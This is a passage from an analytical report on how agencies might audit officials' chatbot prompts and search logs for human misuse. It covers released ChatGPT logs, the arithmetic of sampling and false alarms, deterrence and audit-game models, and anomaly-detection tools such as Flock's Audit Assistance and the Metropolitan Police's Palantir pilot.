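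New Scientist, which obtained UK technology secretary Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts, reported no apparent misuse. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. The software developer Simon Willison called one prompt "poorly considered" in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (2025), but he was criticising Kyle's technique. The podcast question could raise a propriety issue if a minister wanted to promote himself and not his department's work, but the prompt alone would not show his motive.

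The narrower request also made misuse less likely to appear in the release. If a minister used an official tool for private or party purposes, the department could reasonably decide that he had not written those prompts in his official capacity and leave them out.

### Who found what

| Log | Who read it, and why | How much they received | Most serious finding | Outside facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
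| Bellingham and Everett | Two newsrooms studying how cities used ChatGPT | Thousands of pages | Requests to favour one bidder and exclude another | Final tender documents, bids, scores, purchasing rules |
| Kingsland | A journalist looking for laws written with AI | 1,974 sessions by one official | Request to reword an email about a missing hearing | Zoning law, the email as sent, earlier drafts |
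| UK technology secretary | A magazine, after he said he used ChatGPT | His official conversations only | No apparent misuse | What the department left out |

None of these cases began with an agency's own routine review. Bellingham, the clearest example of suspected misuse here, surfaced because reporters with a general interest in AI happened to request the relevant records. Routine reviews may still find misuse that never becomes public, because an agency could discipline the employee privately.

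### Misuse, poor judgement and prompts that only look bad

Breaches of rules about the tool itself are the easiest to establish. KNKX's *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption* (2026) reports that Seattle does not authorise its employees to use ChatGPT, but that chat logs show some of them did, mainly for emails, presentations and grant applications. A reviewer who knows the city's rules can identify that breach without reading the prompts. In Bellingham, the IT employee who pasted in the encampment-tracking code wanted help debugging it. Sanford reported that the city trains staff not to enter confidential information into such tools. Both cases count as misuse, but better training or a safer tool would be a more suitable response than a misconduct inquiry.

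How to classify a breach is less clear when the boss accepts it. Everett's 2024 guidance called for clear labels on AI-generated material released for public policy decisions. In spring 2025 the mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a congressman a letter urging him to support a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt, but it had no label saying so. Franklin told Sanford that she was "quite comfortable" with her team's use of AI. A reviewer who flagged the employee would be enforcing a rule that the mayor did not enforce.

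Some prompts show poor judgement without breaking any evident rule. Bre Garcia, a Bellingham resident, emailed the city to complain that it had not ploughed her snow-covered street. A city employee pasted her email into ChatGPT and added only four words to the reply it generated. When the newsrooms showed Garcia the log, she said she felt "totally dismissed". The city considered this a permissible use of AI.

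Other prompts look worse in isolation than in context. An Everett employee used ChatGPT to write more than 20 letters of support for a $7 million housing grant, in the names of members of Congress, local officials and organisations. The employee also had ChatGPT draft an email asking each supposed supporter whether they would be comfortable signing. Without seeing that request, a reader might suspect forgery. The city's application included 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions. Whether they were genuine depends on whether the signatories agreed, which a reviewer could check by asking them.

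One prompt is hard to classify. An employee gave ChatGPT a link to the campaign website of someone running against their boss and asked for "the arguments to vote against this candidate". This would probably break a rule if the employee was campaigning on city time, but it could also have been private curiosity. The reviewer would need to know when the employee asked, whose account it was, and whether the answer ended up in campaign material.

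### Which logs outsiders get to read

These findings come from logs that somebody agreed to release, so they are a poor guide to what the unreleased logs contain. Even the two most forthcoming cities in Washington produced no chat histories from elected officials. Lund had used both ChatGPT and Claude as mayor of Bellingham, but told Sanford she had not been logged in, so the chats weren't saved. She regarded that work as "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in.

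Employees also seem to have collected some of the logs themselves. Several histories end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export them, probably because the city had just told staff about the records request. There is no evidence that anyone in Bellingham or Everett deleted a damaging conversation before exporting their history, but a reader could not rule that out from a released history.

British ministers' records are patchy for a different reason. In April 2025 DSIT confirmed it held AI prompts by four other ministers but refused to release them. A year later, another request covered Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). The government added that it did use AI tools to support work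 the two ministers direct. Any prompts behind that work would be in their officials' logs, which the request did not cover.

In the United States, no federal appeals court has directly ruled on whether chatbot histories fall under the Freedom of Information Act, as National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains. The case for disclosure is strongest when an agency runs the system and can retrieve the conversations. It is weaker for personal accounts, and weaker still for text that only the AI company holds. So outsiders are least likely to obtain conversations that an official has kept off the agency's systems.

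These gaps probably make misuse look rarer than it is. An official who hands over 1,974 sessions is unlikely to believe that they contain anything terrible, and an official who does believe that has reasons to refuse. News coverage has the opposite effect, because reporters quote the most striking prompts and leave out routine work such as spreadsheets. No one can calculate how far the two distortions offset each other. The newsrooms reported the size of their Washington material in pages, not conversations, so the one suspected case of bid rigging in it can't be used to work out a base rate, even for Bellingham.

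## What sampling and false-alarm arithmetic allow

A team that reads conversations at random would find official misuse very slowly, because nearly everything it reads is innocent. Suppose 10 of the model agency's million daily conversations are misuse. Its 20 readers would come across about one case every 21 working days, and about 210 would occur in that time.

Every input to this arithmetic is an assumption.

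| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1,000,000 |
| Misuse conversations a day | 10 |
| Reading time per conversation | 2 minutes |
| Reading capacity | 20 people, 4,800 conversations a day |
| Recall of automated triage | 90% |
| False alarm rate of automated triage | 1% or 0.1% |

The figure of 10 is the least certain, because no published record gives a base rate for chatbot misuse. It is a tenth of the number in the earlier filter example, and the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

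### Random sampling

Call the base rate p and the number of conversations read n. The chance that any one conversation is innocent is 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them are innocent is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one misuse conversation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.00001 and n = 4,800, the chance that the sample contains any misuse is about 4.7%. On roughly 19 days out of 20, the team would spend 160 working hours reading conversations that contain no misuse. The chance would rise to 38% if the agency had 100 misuse conversations a day, and fall to about 0.5% if it had only one.

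Any single conversation has a 0.48% chance of being read, or about one in 208. Someone who asks a chatbot once for a tender requirement that shuts out a rival bidder will almost certainly go undetected. But someone who misused the chatbot 600 times, about as often as the Braselton police chief ran his searches, would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.9952^600) of having at least one of those conversations sampled. The chance reaches 50% at around 144 conversations.

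But a reader may not recognise misuse when they see it. On average the team would read about three of the 600 conversations. Different people would probably read them, weeks apart, and each conversation might look as ordinary as the licensing analyst's request for inspection notices. If readers recognised one in five of the misuse conversations they read, the chance of catching this person would drop from 94% to about 44%.

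The agency could make misuse easier to recognize by sampling people instead of conversations. With the same effort, the team could read a full day's chats from 480 employees. Each conversation would still have a 0.48% chance of being sampled, but the reader would see the second request next to the first and third. Each employee would be sampled about once every 208 working days, or roughly once a year, and a colleague would read everything they had typed that day.

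### What a clean sample proves

Surgeons sometimes report that a new operation has had no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they apply the rule of three, which it credits to Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

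The 3 comes from the same formula as before, (1 − p)^n, which gives the chance of a clean sample. The highest base rate that a clean sample leaves plausible is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this value is close to 3/n for small p.

For 4,800 clean conversations, the limit is 3/4,800, or 0.0625%. That allows up to 625 cases of misuse in a day with a million conversations. A manager could truthfully report that the team had read 4,800 conversations and found nothing, even if the agency had more than 60 times as much misuse as assumed in the model.

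More reading lowers the limit slowly. After a clean week of five working days, it falls to 125 cases a day. To show with the same confidence that misuse does not exceed 10 cases a day, the team would need to read 300,000 conversations in a row without finding any, which would take about three months. These limits hold only if readers recognise all the misuse they read. If they miss half of it, the limits double, and the limit after a clean first day becomes 1,250 cases. The limits also apply to conversations rather than people, so 625 cases could come from 625 people or from a few dozen who misuse the system repeatedly.

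### Adding triage

If software instead screens every conversation first and flags nine of the ten that are misuse, the team's results depend on how many innocent conversations it also flags.

| | Random sample | Triage, 1% false alarm rate | Triage, 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | None | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conversations the team reads | 4,800 | 4,800 of the flags, picked at random | All the flags |
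| Misuse among those it reads | 0.05 a day | 4.3 a day | 9 a day |
| Innocent conversations it reads | About 4,800 | About 4,800 | About 1,000 |
| Share of its reading that is misuse | 0.001% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct in either version, but at the 0.1% false alarm rate the filter shows readers almost 190 times as much misuse as random sampling does, for about a fifth of the reading. The poorer filter produces twice as many flags as the team can read, but it still shows them 90 times as much misuse as random sampling does.

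Reviewers using a filter would read about 1,000 innocent conversations each day, or 250,000 in a year of 250 working days. Random sampling at full capacity would expose more, about 1.2 million a year, but spread the exposure evenly across the staff. A filter would repeatedly flag people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as fraud investigators who paste in lists of names.

Two minutes is also only enough time to dismiss a flag. If readers dismissed nine flags in ten at that speed, they would still have a hundred or so to investigate each day. Spending two hours on each, to find out where a list came from or what was in the final version of an email, would take about 200 hours a day, more than the 160 the team has. A better filter would reduce both the reading and the number of employees whose managers get a call about them.

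The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test alone and ignoring how rare the event is. In 2000, Axelsson applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using an imaginary office with a couple of dozen users whose computers produce a million audit records a day. Two intrusions occur daily and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would be correct.

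Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems far more than missed intrusions do. The model agency's numbers are consistent with this. For half of its flags to be right, the filter could flag only nine innocent conversations a day, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 111,000. The better of the two filters in the table has a rate about 110 times that.

He set such a high standard because a person has to answer the alarms. He argued that if half of them are false, most operators will have lost faith in the device and will probably ignore it. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and ships. An alarm there interrupts other work, whereas going through flags is a reviewer's whole job, so the model agency's readers might tolerate a much higher share of false alarms. With 1,000 flags a day, each reader would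 see a real case about every second working day. Under random sampling, each would see one about every 417 working days, and it is hard to believe that anyone would still be paying attention. The agency could test their attention by slipping invented cases of misuse into the queue and counting how many they catch.

### Checking what triage misses

By reading every flag, the agency can measure the filter's precision but not its recall, because the misuse the filter missed is in conversations nobody read. A filter that finds nine cases a day could be catching 90% of ten cases or 9% of a hundred, and the agency couldn't tell which from the flags alone.

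Almost all unflagged conversations will be innocent whether or not the filter works. In the model agency, about 999,000 conversations pass without a flag, and only one of them is misuse. If the filter flagged nothing at all, 99.999% of the unflagged conversations would still be innocent. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The supplier of a worthless filter could truthfully advertise that more than 99.99% of the conversations it clears are innocent.

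To estimate what the filter misses, the team must read a random sample of unflagged conversations. At the 0.1% false alarm rate, it has capacity left to read about 3,800 of these a day. The rule of three shows how long it would take to learn anything from them, assuming the filter keeps producing nine cases a day and every conversation in the sample is clean.

| Clean reading of unflagged conversations | Missed misuse still possible, per day | Recall is at least |
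|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 790 | 1% |
| 20 working days | About 40 | 19% |
| 250 working days | About 3 | 74% |

If a year of reading found no missed cases, the agency could claim a recall of about three-quarters, but not yet the 90% assumed in the model. Each conversation in one day's sample represents about 264 others, so a single missed case found that day would imply that a few hundred were missed, with a very wide margin of error.

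Invented test cases give a much quicker estimate of recall. If the agency plants 200 of them in the log and the filter flags 180, the agency has a fair estimate within a day. But the estimate holds only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of and the wording they used. The random sample is slow and expensive, but it can reveal a kind of misuse that no one had imagined. It also means that any conversation might be read, which matters once officials begin to adapt.

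### Deterrence

The calculations so far treat misuse as a fixed number of conversations waiting for someone to find them. Officials who know about the review can stop, carry on more carefully, or move elsewhere. Economists have modelled this choice since Gary Becker's work on crime and punishment in 1968. In its simplest form, a person refrains from misuse when

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from misuse

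Suppose an official could sell a piece of information for $500. If a random sample of 0.48% were the only check, the official would have to lose about $104,000 if caught for the expected loss to equal the gain. With triage that flags 90% of misuse, a loss of about $556 would be enough. Both figures assume that the agency recognises and punishes every case it reads. If it recognised only one in five, they would rise to about $520,000 and $2,800.

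Dismissal could cost a career civil servant more than $104,000, so even a small random sample might deter some people, as long as they believed the checks were real. The formula fits other motives less well. A jealous ex-partner may not weigh the odds at all. The employee in Bellingham seems to have regarded competitive bidding as a formality, and people who see little wrong with their actions have little reason to think about the penalty.

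Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a version of this condition for applicants who might fake information, for instance on a loan form. In their model, the gain is the advantage of cheating over the best honest alternative. In one example, faking an asset report takes 0.2 units of effort, earning a real credential takes 0.6, and the penalty for getting caught is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the effort and expected penalty of faking total 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant fakes. At 40% the total is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. An agency could also encourage honesty by making the honest route easier, for instance by giving staff a faster way to buy software they have already tested.

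A person deciding whether to cheat considers only the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a small chance of a harsh penalty deters as well as a large chance of a mild one. The choice between them matters to everyone else because audits sometimes accuse the innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, in their model, total welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter cheating, and any further auditing reduces it. An organisation that isn't harmed by false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties. This result is about an idealised lender, but the same incentive is easy to recognise in departments that rarely check their logs and dismiss anyone they flag.

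### Audit games

Triage creates another problem if officials can work out what the team reads first. Audit games are mathematical models of this situation. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that inspects its employees' access to patient records. The hospital first commits to a probability of inspecting each possible target and to a level of punishment. The employee learns this policy and then chooses the violation that benefits them most. A game in which one side commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. Because the model assumes that staff know the policy, the policy should still work after they find out what it is.

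An invented example shows why the hospital should choose at random which file to check. Suppose an employee gains 2 units from looking at a celebrity's file undetected, gains 1 from looking at a neighbour's, and loses 1 if caught. The auditor can check only one of the two files.

- If the auditor always checks the celebrity's file, the employee opens the neighbour's and gains 1.
- If the auditor tosses a coin, the employee opens the celebrity's file, with an expected gain of 0.5.
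- If the auditor checks the celebrity's file 60% of the time and the neighbour's 40%, either choice has an expected gain of 0.2, which is the lowest the auditor can achieve.

The auditor inspects the more tempting file more often but still sometimes inspects the other. To remove the remaining gain, the hospital has to add inspections or raise the penalty. In the model, punishment also lowers productivity by making the workplace fearful, and this makes the best policy hard to compute. Computers can quickly solve the problem for a fixed penalty using standard methods, but finding the best penalty is difficult. Blocki and colleagues' main result is an efficient method that gets as close to the best policy as the user wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors and to a separate punishment for each target.

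Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee supplied data for a more realistic version. Its staff open patient records around 1.8 million times on a working day, and its software raises more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officers can investigate. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled an auditor who chooses a random order for checking the types of alert and a limit on the time spent on each type. They proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also developed an approximate method that came within about 1% of the best answer on a small test problem.

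They tried the shortcut on 28 working days of Vanderbilt's logs, with seven types of alert, such as one for an employee and a patient who share a surname or an address. In the simulation, auditing less than a quarter of these alerts deterred every potential snooper. Auditing the most serious type of alert first, as many managers would do by instinct, performed very poorly because snoopers could predict it and snoop in ways that triggered a less serious type.

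The snoopers in that test were simulated. The researchers picked 50 employees, treated them all as potential violators, and assigned what they described as ad hoc values to the benefit of snooping and the penalty for it. So the result is much stronger evidence for unpredictable auditing than for "a quarter" as a target elsewhere. Yan and colleagues also acknowledged that their model assumes attackers are fully rational and the auditor knows who the potential attackers are.

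A later model adds a warning. When a request looks suspicious, the system can immediately tell the user that the access may be investigated and ask whether to proceed. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 10 million record accesses with more than 26,000 alerts. In its simulations, an auditor who could choose when to warn and when to audit did consistently better than one who could not warn. The model also counts it as a loss when a warning scares off a legitimate user. At the model agency, a warning on every flag would interrupt about 1,000 innocent conversations a day at the 0.1% false alarm rate and 10,000 at the 1% rate.

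### Why free text fits these models badly

In the Vanderbilt models, each suspicious access belongs to one of a fixed list of types, and the user can do little to change the type. A nurse who wants to read her neighbour's file has to open it, whereas an official using a chatbot can reword a request, split it over several days, or leave out the name that would trigger the filter. Warnings could make this worse, because the official could keep rephrasing until none appeared and so learn what the filter lets through.

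The models also require an estimate of how many innocent alerts of each type to expect, which Yan and colleagues based on past logs. That is reasonable in a hospital where the work changes slowly. An agency whose staff are still learning what a chatbot can do lacks a stable history to estimate from, and a new feature or deadline could double the number of alerts in a week.

A more serious difficulty is that these models usually assume an audit reveals the truth. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use the example of Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. If the agency audits an applicant who has understated her savings, it finds out. Under that assumption, they prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never make the agency worse off. This no longer holds when audits sometimes accuse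 innocent people, as in the work of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti. Prompt review is an audit of this second kind, because a reader cannot tell from the licensing analyst's conversation alone whether she misused the tool. If the agency raised its penalties, it would also increase the harm done by misjudging her.

Blocki and colleagues also assume that outsiders such as journalists or government investigators eventually discover the violations that the auditor misses. The organisation then faces consequences for its neglect, which gives it a reason to audit. Outsiders may never discover chatbot misuse, so an agency that reads none of its prompt logs may never face those consequences.

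An official who fears review can use a private chatbot on a phone instead. In audit-game terms, this is a target the agency cannot inspect. The private tool lacks the agency's files, and pasting them in may break another rule. Those drawbacks hardly matter when a request needs no files, such as help with wording a pretext, so reviewing the official log will deter that kind of misuse least.

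## Detecting unusual patterns in who searched, when and for whom

Anomaly detection can flag suspicious log entries by how often an official searches, at what hour, and how many times for the same person, without analysing the text of the prompts. Police forces and hospitals already use it this way, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### From a count to an alert

Suppose a police department scores every officer once a week. For each signal, a computer subtracts the usual figure from the officer's figure and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the figure normally varies. A score of 2 means the officer's figure is two standard deviations above usual, and any figure below usual scores zero. The figures here, for a patrol officer numbered 4417, are invented.

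| Signal, over one week | Officer 4417 | Usual figure | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, against the officer's own past | 32 | 20 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Searches, against other patrol officers | 32 | 24 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Off-duty searches, against other patrol officers | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Most searches for any one plate, against other patrol officers | 11 | 2 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **13.4** |

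The department must then decide what total should trigger an alert. Assume it has 200 officers and an administrator with time to investigate four alerts a week. The computer scores every officer for every week of the past year, which gives 10,400 totals, and finds the total that only 2% of them exceeded, an average of four a week. If that total is 9, Officer 4417 triggers an alert. The score cannot show whether the plate belongs to a former partner or to a burglar whom a sergeant asked the officer to watch.

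A threshold chosen this way produces about four alerts a week even if nobody in the department misuses the system. It also misses misuse spread over many weeks. An officer who looks up an ex three times a week while on duty, and otherwise searches as usual, would score about 0.7 every week and never trigger an alert, despite making 156 of these searches in a year. A yearly count would catch this officer. If officers typically search their most-searched plate 15 times a year, with a standard deviation of 10, this officer would score 14.1. The department would need both counts, and each additional count adds false alarms.

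### Flock's Audit Assistance

Audit Assistance, a free and optional tool that Flock introduced in April 2026, is of this kind. The launch announcement, Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026), says the tool continuously monitors activity and flags search patterns "that fall outside an agency's typical usage". FOX 13's *Flock adds new guardrails* gives repeated searches for the same plate and searches by off-duty officers as examples, and ConsumerAffairs' *Police have abused Flock cameras* gives clusters of late-night searches. None of these descriptions includes the weights or the threshold.

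On 13 August, Flock announced that all its customer agencies must use the tool by the end of the year. About a third had already switched it on. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* reports that the system will lock out a user whose searches look unusual until an administrator has reviewed them. Case numbers, which agencies could previously choose whether to require, will also become compulsory. Officers can skip the number in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.

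Flock Safety cites the misuse that agencies keep finding with its audit tool as evidence that the tool works. *Flock's Audit Assistance Tool Identifies Misuse Across Multiple Cases* (Flock Safety, 2026) credits it with investigations, dismissals and arrests, but doesn't say how many. In August, for example, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. The department said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's audit function (Rankin and Lauer, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, 2026). Flock also argues, in *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026), that bad officers would behave badly without the technology too, and would be less likely to get caught.

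The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) supports giving Flock's audit tool to every department but objects to treating arrests as proof that it works. It argues, correctly, that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether Flock is catching 95% of them or 5% (the tool's recall). Flock has said that agencies identified more misuse after the tool arrived, but that would be true at either figure. The tool also arrived during a public backlash, so some departments may have found misuse because they were under pressure to look for it. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that firings and arrests in Georgia followed protests at local government meetings.

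The ACLU wrote in August that nobody had independently evaluated the tool, and nobody appears to have published a test since. Flock keeps permanent search logs, so an outside researcher could fairly easily start one by running the tool on the old logs of officers whose misuse a court or department has since established, and recording how many it flags and how early. An officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in under two years, giving reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics". The tool ought to flag him within weeks. This test would overstate recall, because the known cases lean towards officers who searched a great deal, so a poor result would be strong evidence against the tool.

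The police department in McDonough, Georgia, has provided a rare count of flags. WSB-TV (2026) reported that Flock's system flagged 32 searches there between January and July 2026, and that the department reviewed them all and found that they complied with its policy. The department was judging its own officers, and the report does not describe how it checked. Even if it was right about every search, 32 flags are too few to judge the tool by. If 1% of flags were real misuse, a slightly higher share than the better filter achieved in the model agency, a set of 32 would still contain no misuse almost three times in four.

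The lockout makes false alarms more disruptive. If every flag in McDonough had triggered one, the department would have suspended an officer's access 32 times in seven months for proper searches. An administrator who has never seen a flag turn out to be misuse will be tempted to clear the next one quickly when a detective is waiting to get back to work. The reviewer may also be the person misusing the system, and a lockout would not have stopped Braselton's police chief if he could have lifted it himself.

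### Clearing the accesses that have an explanation

*Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes software that looks for innocent accesses to hospital patients' files, rather than suspicious ones. If a patient has an appointment with a doctor, the hospital's database already contains the reason the doctor opened her file. The software searches for a chain of records linking the patient to the employee, such as an appointment with someone in the employee's department. It sets aside every access with such a chain and leaves the others for a reviewer. HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, did this matching by hand, which is a large part of why checking a single patient's file took days.

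Fabbri and LeFevre tried the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System. The logs covered about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the files of 124,000 patients. A few simple explanations accounted for 90% of the accesses, but the most common one was that the employee had opened the same patient's file before. When the researchers looked only at first accesses, appointments, visits and documents explained just 11%, mainly because the records named the doctor in charge but not the nurses who worked with that doctor.

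To fill this gap, the researchers used software to infer which employees worked together from the files they opened during the first six days. With these groups added, they could explain more than 94% of all accesses on the seventh day. If the same share held all week, up to 270,000 accesses would still lack an explanation, and reading them at two minutes each would take 9,000 hours.

The method also clears some accesses that it shouldn't. If a nurse opens her ex-husband's file on Monday, that access counts as an explanation for opening it again on Tuesday. A hospital could prevent this by accepting a repeat access only if the first had its own explanation. It would be harder to catch a nurse in the cancer centre who looks up a neighbour being treated there, because she belongs to the group that treats him.

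The Michigan test could not measure how often this happens, because it contained no known snooping. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient, and counted how many fakes the software explained. With the working groups, more than 90% of the accesses it explained were real. But snoopers look up neighbours, colleagues and relatives, who are more likely than random patients to have some innocent link to them in the database. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the software explained more accesses, but the share that were real fell to 66% at the same level of grouping.

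Denmark has used a similar check nationally, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, a paper comparing Denmark with Estonia and Australia. If a general practitioner or specialist opens a citizen's record and the authorities have no record of a hospital admission, payment or referral linking the two, the citizen gets a letter. Patients are well placed to judge whether the access was proper because they know whether they saw the doctor and whether the doctor is a former spouse. Denmark also audits a random sample of log files. The country detects a small number of abuse cases each year, a few serious enough for a criminal sentence.

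*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) reports much better results, but on simulated data. Hoang simulated 500 sessions in which staff at eight hospitals and clinics opened shared records, and planted 99 anomalies among them. Simple rules caught all 99, and about 85% of their alerts were correct. The rules used fields such as the hour and whether the employee worked for a different provider from the one that held the record. Hoang also tried Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags entries that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. It raised fewer alerts but missed some of the anomalies.

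Those percentages would not hold in a real log. A fifth of Hoang's sessions were anomalies, and the rules wrongly flagged about 17 of the 401 normal ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 4.4%. At that rate, the model agency would get about 44,000 false alarms a day for its 10 cases of misuse. Hoang also planted the anomalies and chose the rules that found them. Hoang defends using synthetic data by arguing that hospitals can seldom share real logs because of privacy and liability. Anyone who wanted to test a detector on officials' prompts would face the same obstacle.

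### The Metropolitan Police pilot

London's police force has gone further by combining many kinds of records. HR Grapevine's *'Automated suspicion'* (2026) reported that the force had declined to say whether it used technology from Palantir, an American data company, but confirmed in February 2026 that it was using the company's software to analyse staff sickness, absence and overtime. The force's data protection assessment, obtained for Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot*, describes about 90 data sources covering more than 50,000 employees. The software looks for combinations, such as an officer who rarely comes to work and has declared a second job.

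In April the Metropolitan Police published the results of one week's work with the system:

- Police arrested two officers in cases of serious corruption and criminality, and suspended two more.
- The force was assessing 98 officers for misconduct over abuse of the shift-rostering system, and had sent prevention notices to about 500 others.
- It was assessing 42 senior leaders over serious breaches of its rules on working from home.
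- It was investigating 12 officers for gross misconduct because they had allegedly failed to declare that they were Freemasons, and had sent notices to another 30.

Press reports differ on some of the counts. Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use after rogue officer crackdown* gives 598 warning notices for roster abuse, which looks like the sum of the force's 98 and 500. By late April the number of arrests had risen to three.

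Most of these people were under assessment or investigation, and the force did not say how many others the software had flagged but investigators had cleared. It does not appear to have published the outcomes of the 98 roster cases. In one case, the head of the force's volunteer officers was dismissed after investigators found he had used his work phone to copy intimate images of a woman, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*. The investigators had used Palantir's software together with the force's existing monitoring of work devices, so it is unclear how much the software contributed.

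Anomaly detection also contributed little to some of the results. Operational officers must spend at least 80% of their working time in the office, and a computer can compare attendance with that figure without calculating what is usual. The pilot is better evidence for combining records an employer already holds than for statistical scores of unusual behaviour.

The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 frontline officers, said the force had never told it that an upgrade to staff monitoring would include Palantir's AI. In Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026), it objected to "automated suspicion" and to what it described as round-the-clock location tracking. It warned that managers could use the data to question overtime or sickness absence without finding out the context, and advised members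 to be extremely cautious about carrying work devices off duty.

The force's own documents lend some support to that complaint. When asked whether it would consult the staff whose data it was using, the project team answered "Considered and not required". The force's data protection officer later recommended telling the staff. The assessment also lists logging of access to the new system as "planned but not yet in place", so the force could not yet fully record who was using a tool meant partly to find misuse of police computers.

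The contract was originally due to end in January 2026. In December, Palantir's UK chief executive told a London Assembly committee that the force was running a pilot with the company on "integrity problems" (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). The work had therefore either continued or resumed.

### New staff, unusual work and common misuse

A new employee has no search history to compare with. The usual remedy is to compare them with colleagues, but new staff search differently while they learn the job, and some change roles quickly. At Michigan, trainee doctors and medical students could change departments as often as once a week, so software that grouped people by job title would have compared them with the wrong colleagues. Most staff are also new to chatbots, so their past use may be a poor guide to what is normal for them. An employee who discovers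 in March that the chatbot can handle spreadsheets may use it five times as much in April, and the score that compares them with their own past will jump even though they have done nothing wrong.

Some employees' searches will always look unusual because of their jobs. The Michigan employees whose accesses most often lacked an explanation included anaesthetists and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines across the hospital, because they see patients who have no recorded link to them. In a government office, internal auditors and staff who answer public-records requests would be in the same position. Reviewers will tire of clearing the same people and may exempt them from alerts, which would leave the employees with the widest access under the least scrutiny. Comparing them only with others in the same job is safer, although a team of four gives a poor idea of what is normal.

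Widespread misuse creates the opposite problem because it raises the average. If personal searches were so common that patrol officers averaged four off-duty searches a week, with a standard deviation of 2, Officer 4417's five would score 0.5 instead of 4.0. A tool that compares searches with an agency's typical usage therefore works worst where misuse is most common. If the officer in Niceville, Florida, was right that nearly everyone in his department misused its search system, such a tool might have found little there. Comparing the department with similar ones would help. So would fixed rules, such as an alert for any search of a colleague's or relative's plate, because they work the same way however many people break them.

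### What carries over to chatbots

An agency can record how many conversations an employee has, when they take place and how large the attached files are without reading the conversations or files. These records could expose someone who uploads thousands of case files at midnight in the week before resigning. They are less informative about ordinary use, since one employee may need 40 short conversations to fix a formula while another writes an entire policy in a single conversation.

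Repeated interest in one person is the most promising signal to borrow from licence-plate systems, but it is harder to detect in prompt logs because chatbot users mention people in the middle of sentences. Software would have to find the names and link "J. Alvarez", "Jo" and a case number to the same person before it could count the mentions. It would also need the employee's caseload, because a social worker may properly ask about the same family every day for months.

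Unusual search patterns are easier to detect if the chatbot can look things up in the agency's databases. Each look-up can then create an ordinary access-log entry with a named target, and the agency can apply the methods that hospitals and police forces use. This works only if the chatbot passes on the employee's identity. If it queries the database through one shared account, the access log will show every look-up as coming from the same user.

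None of these signals would have flagged the Bellingham employee, whose work at the time included drafting tender documents. Typing a request for a requirement that excludes one bidder takes about as long as typing a request for any other requirement. The signals wouldn't have flagged the licensing analyst either, because she held one 17-minute conversation in the early afternoon about one spreadsheet. Explanation-based auditing would also clear her because licence renewals are her job.

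## Using language models to read prompts first

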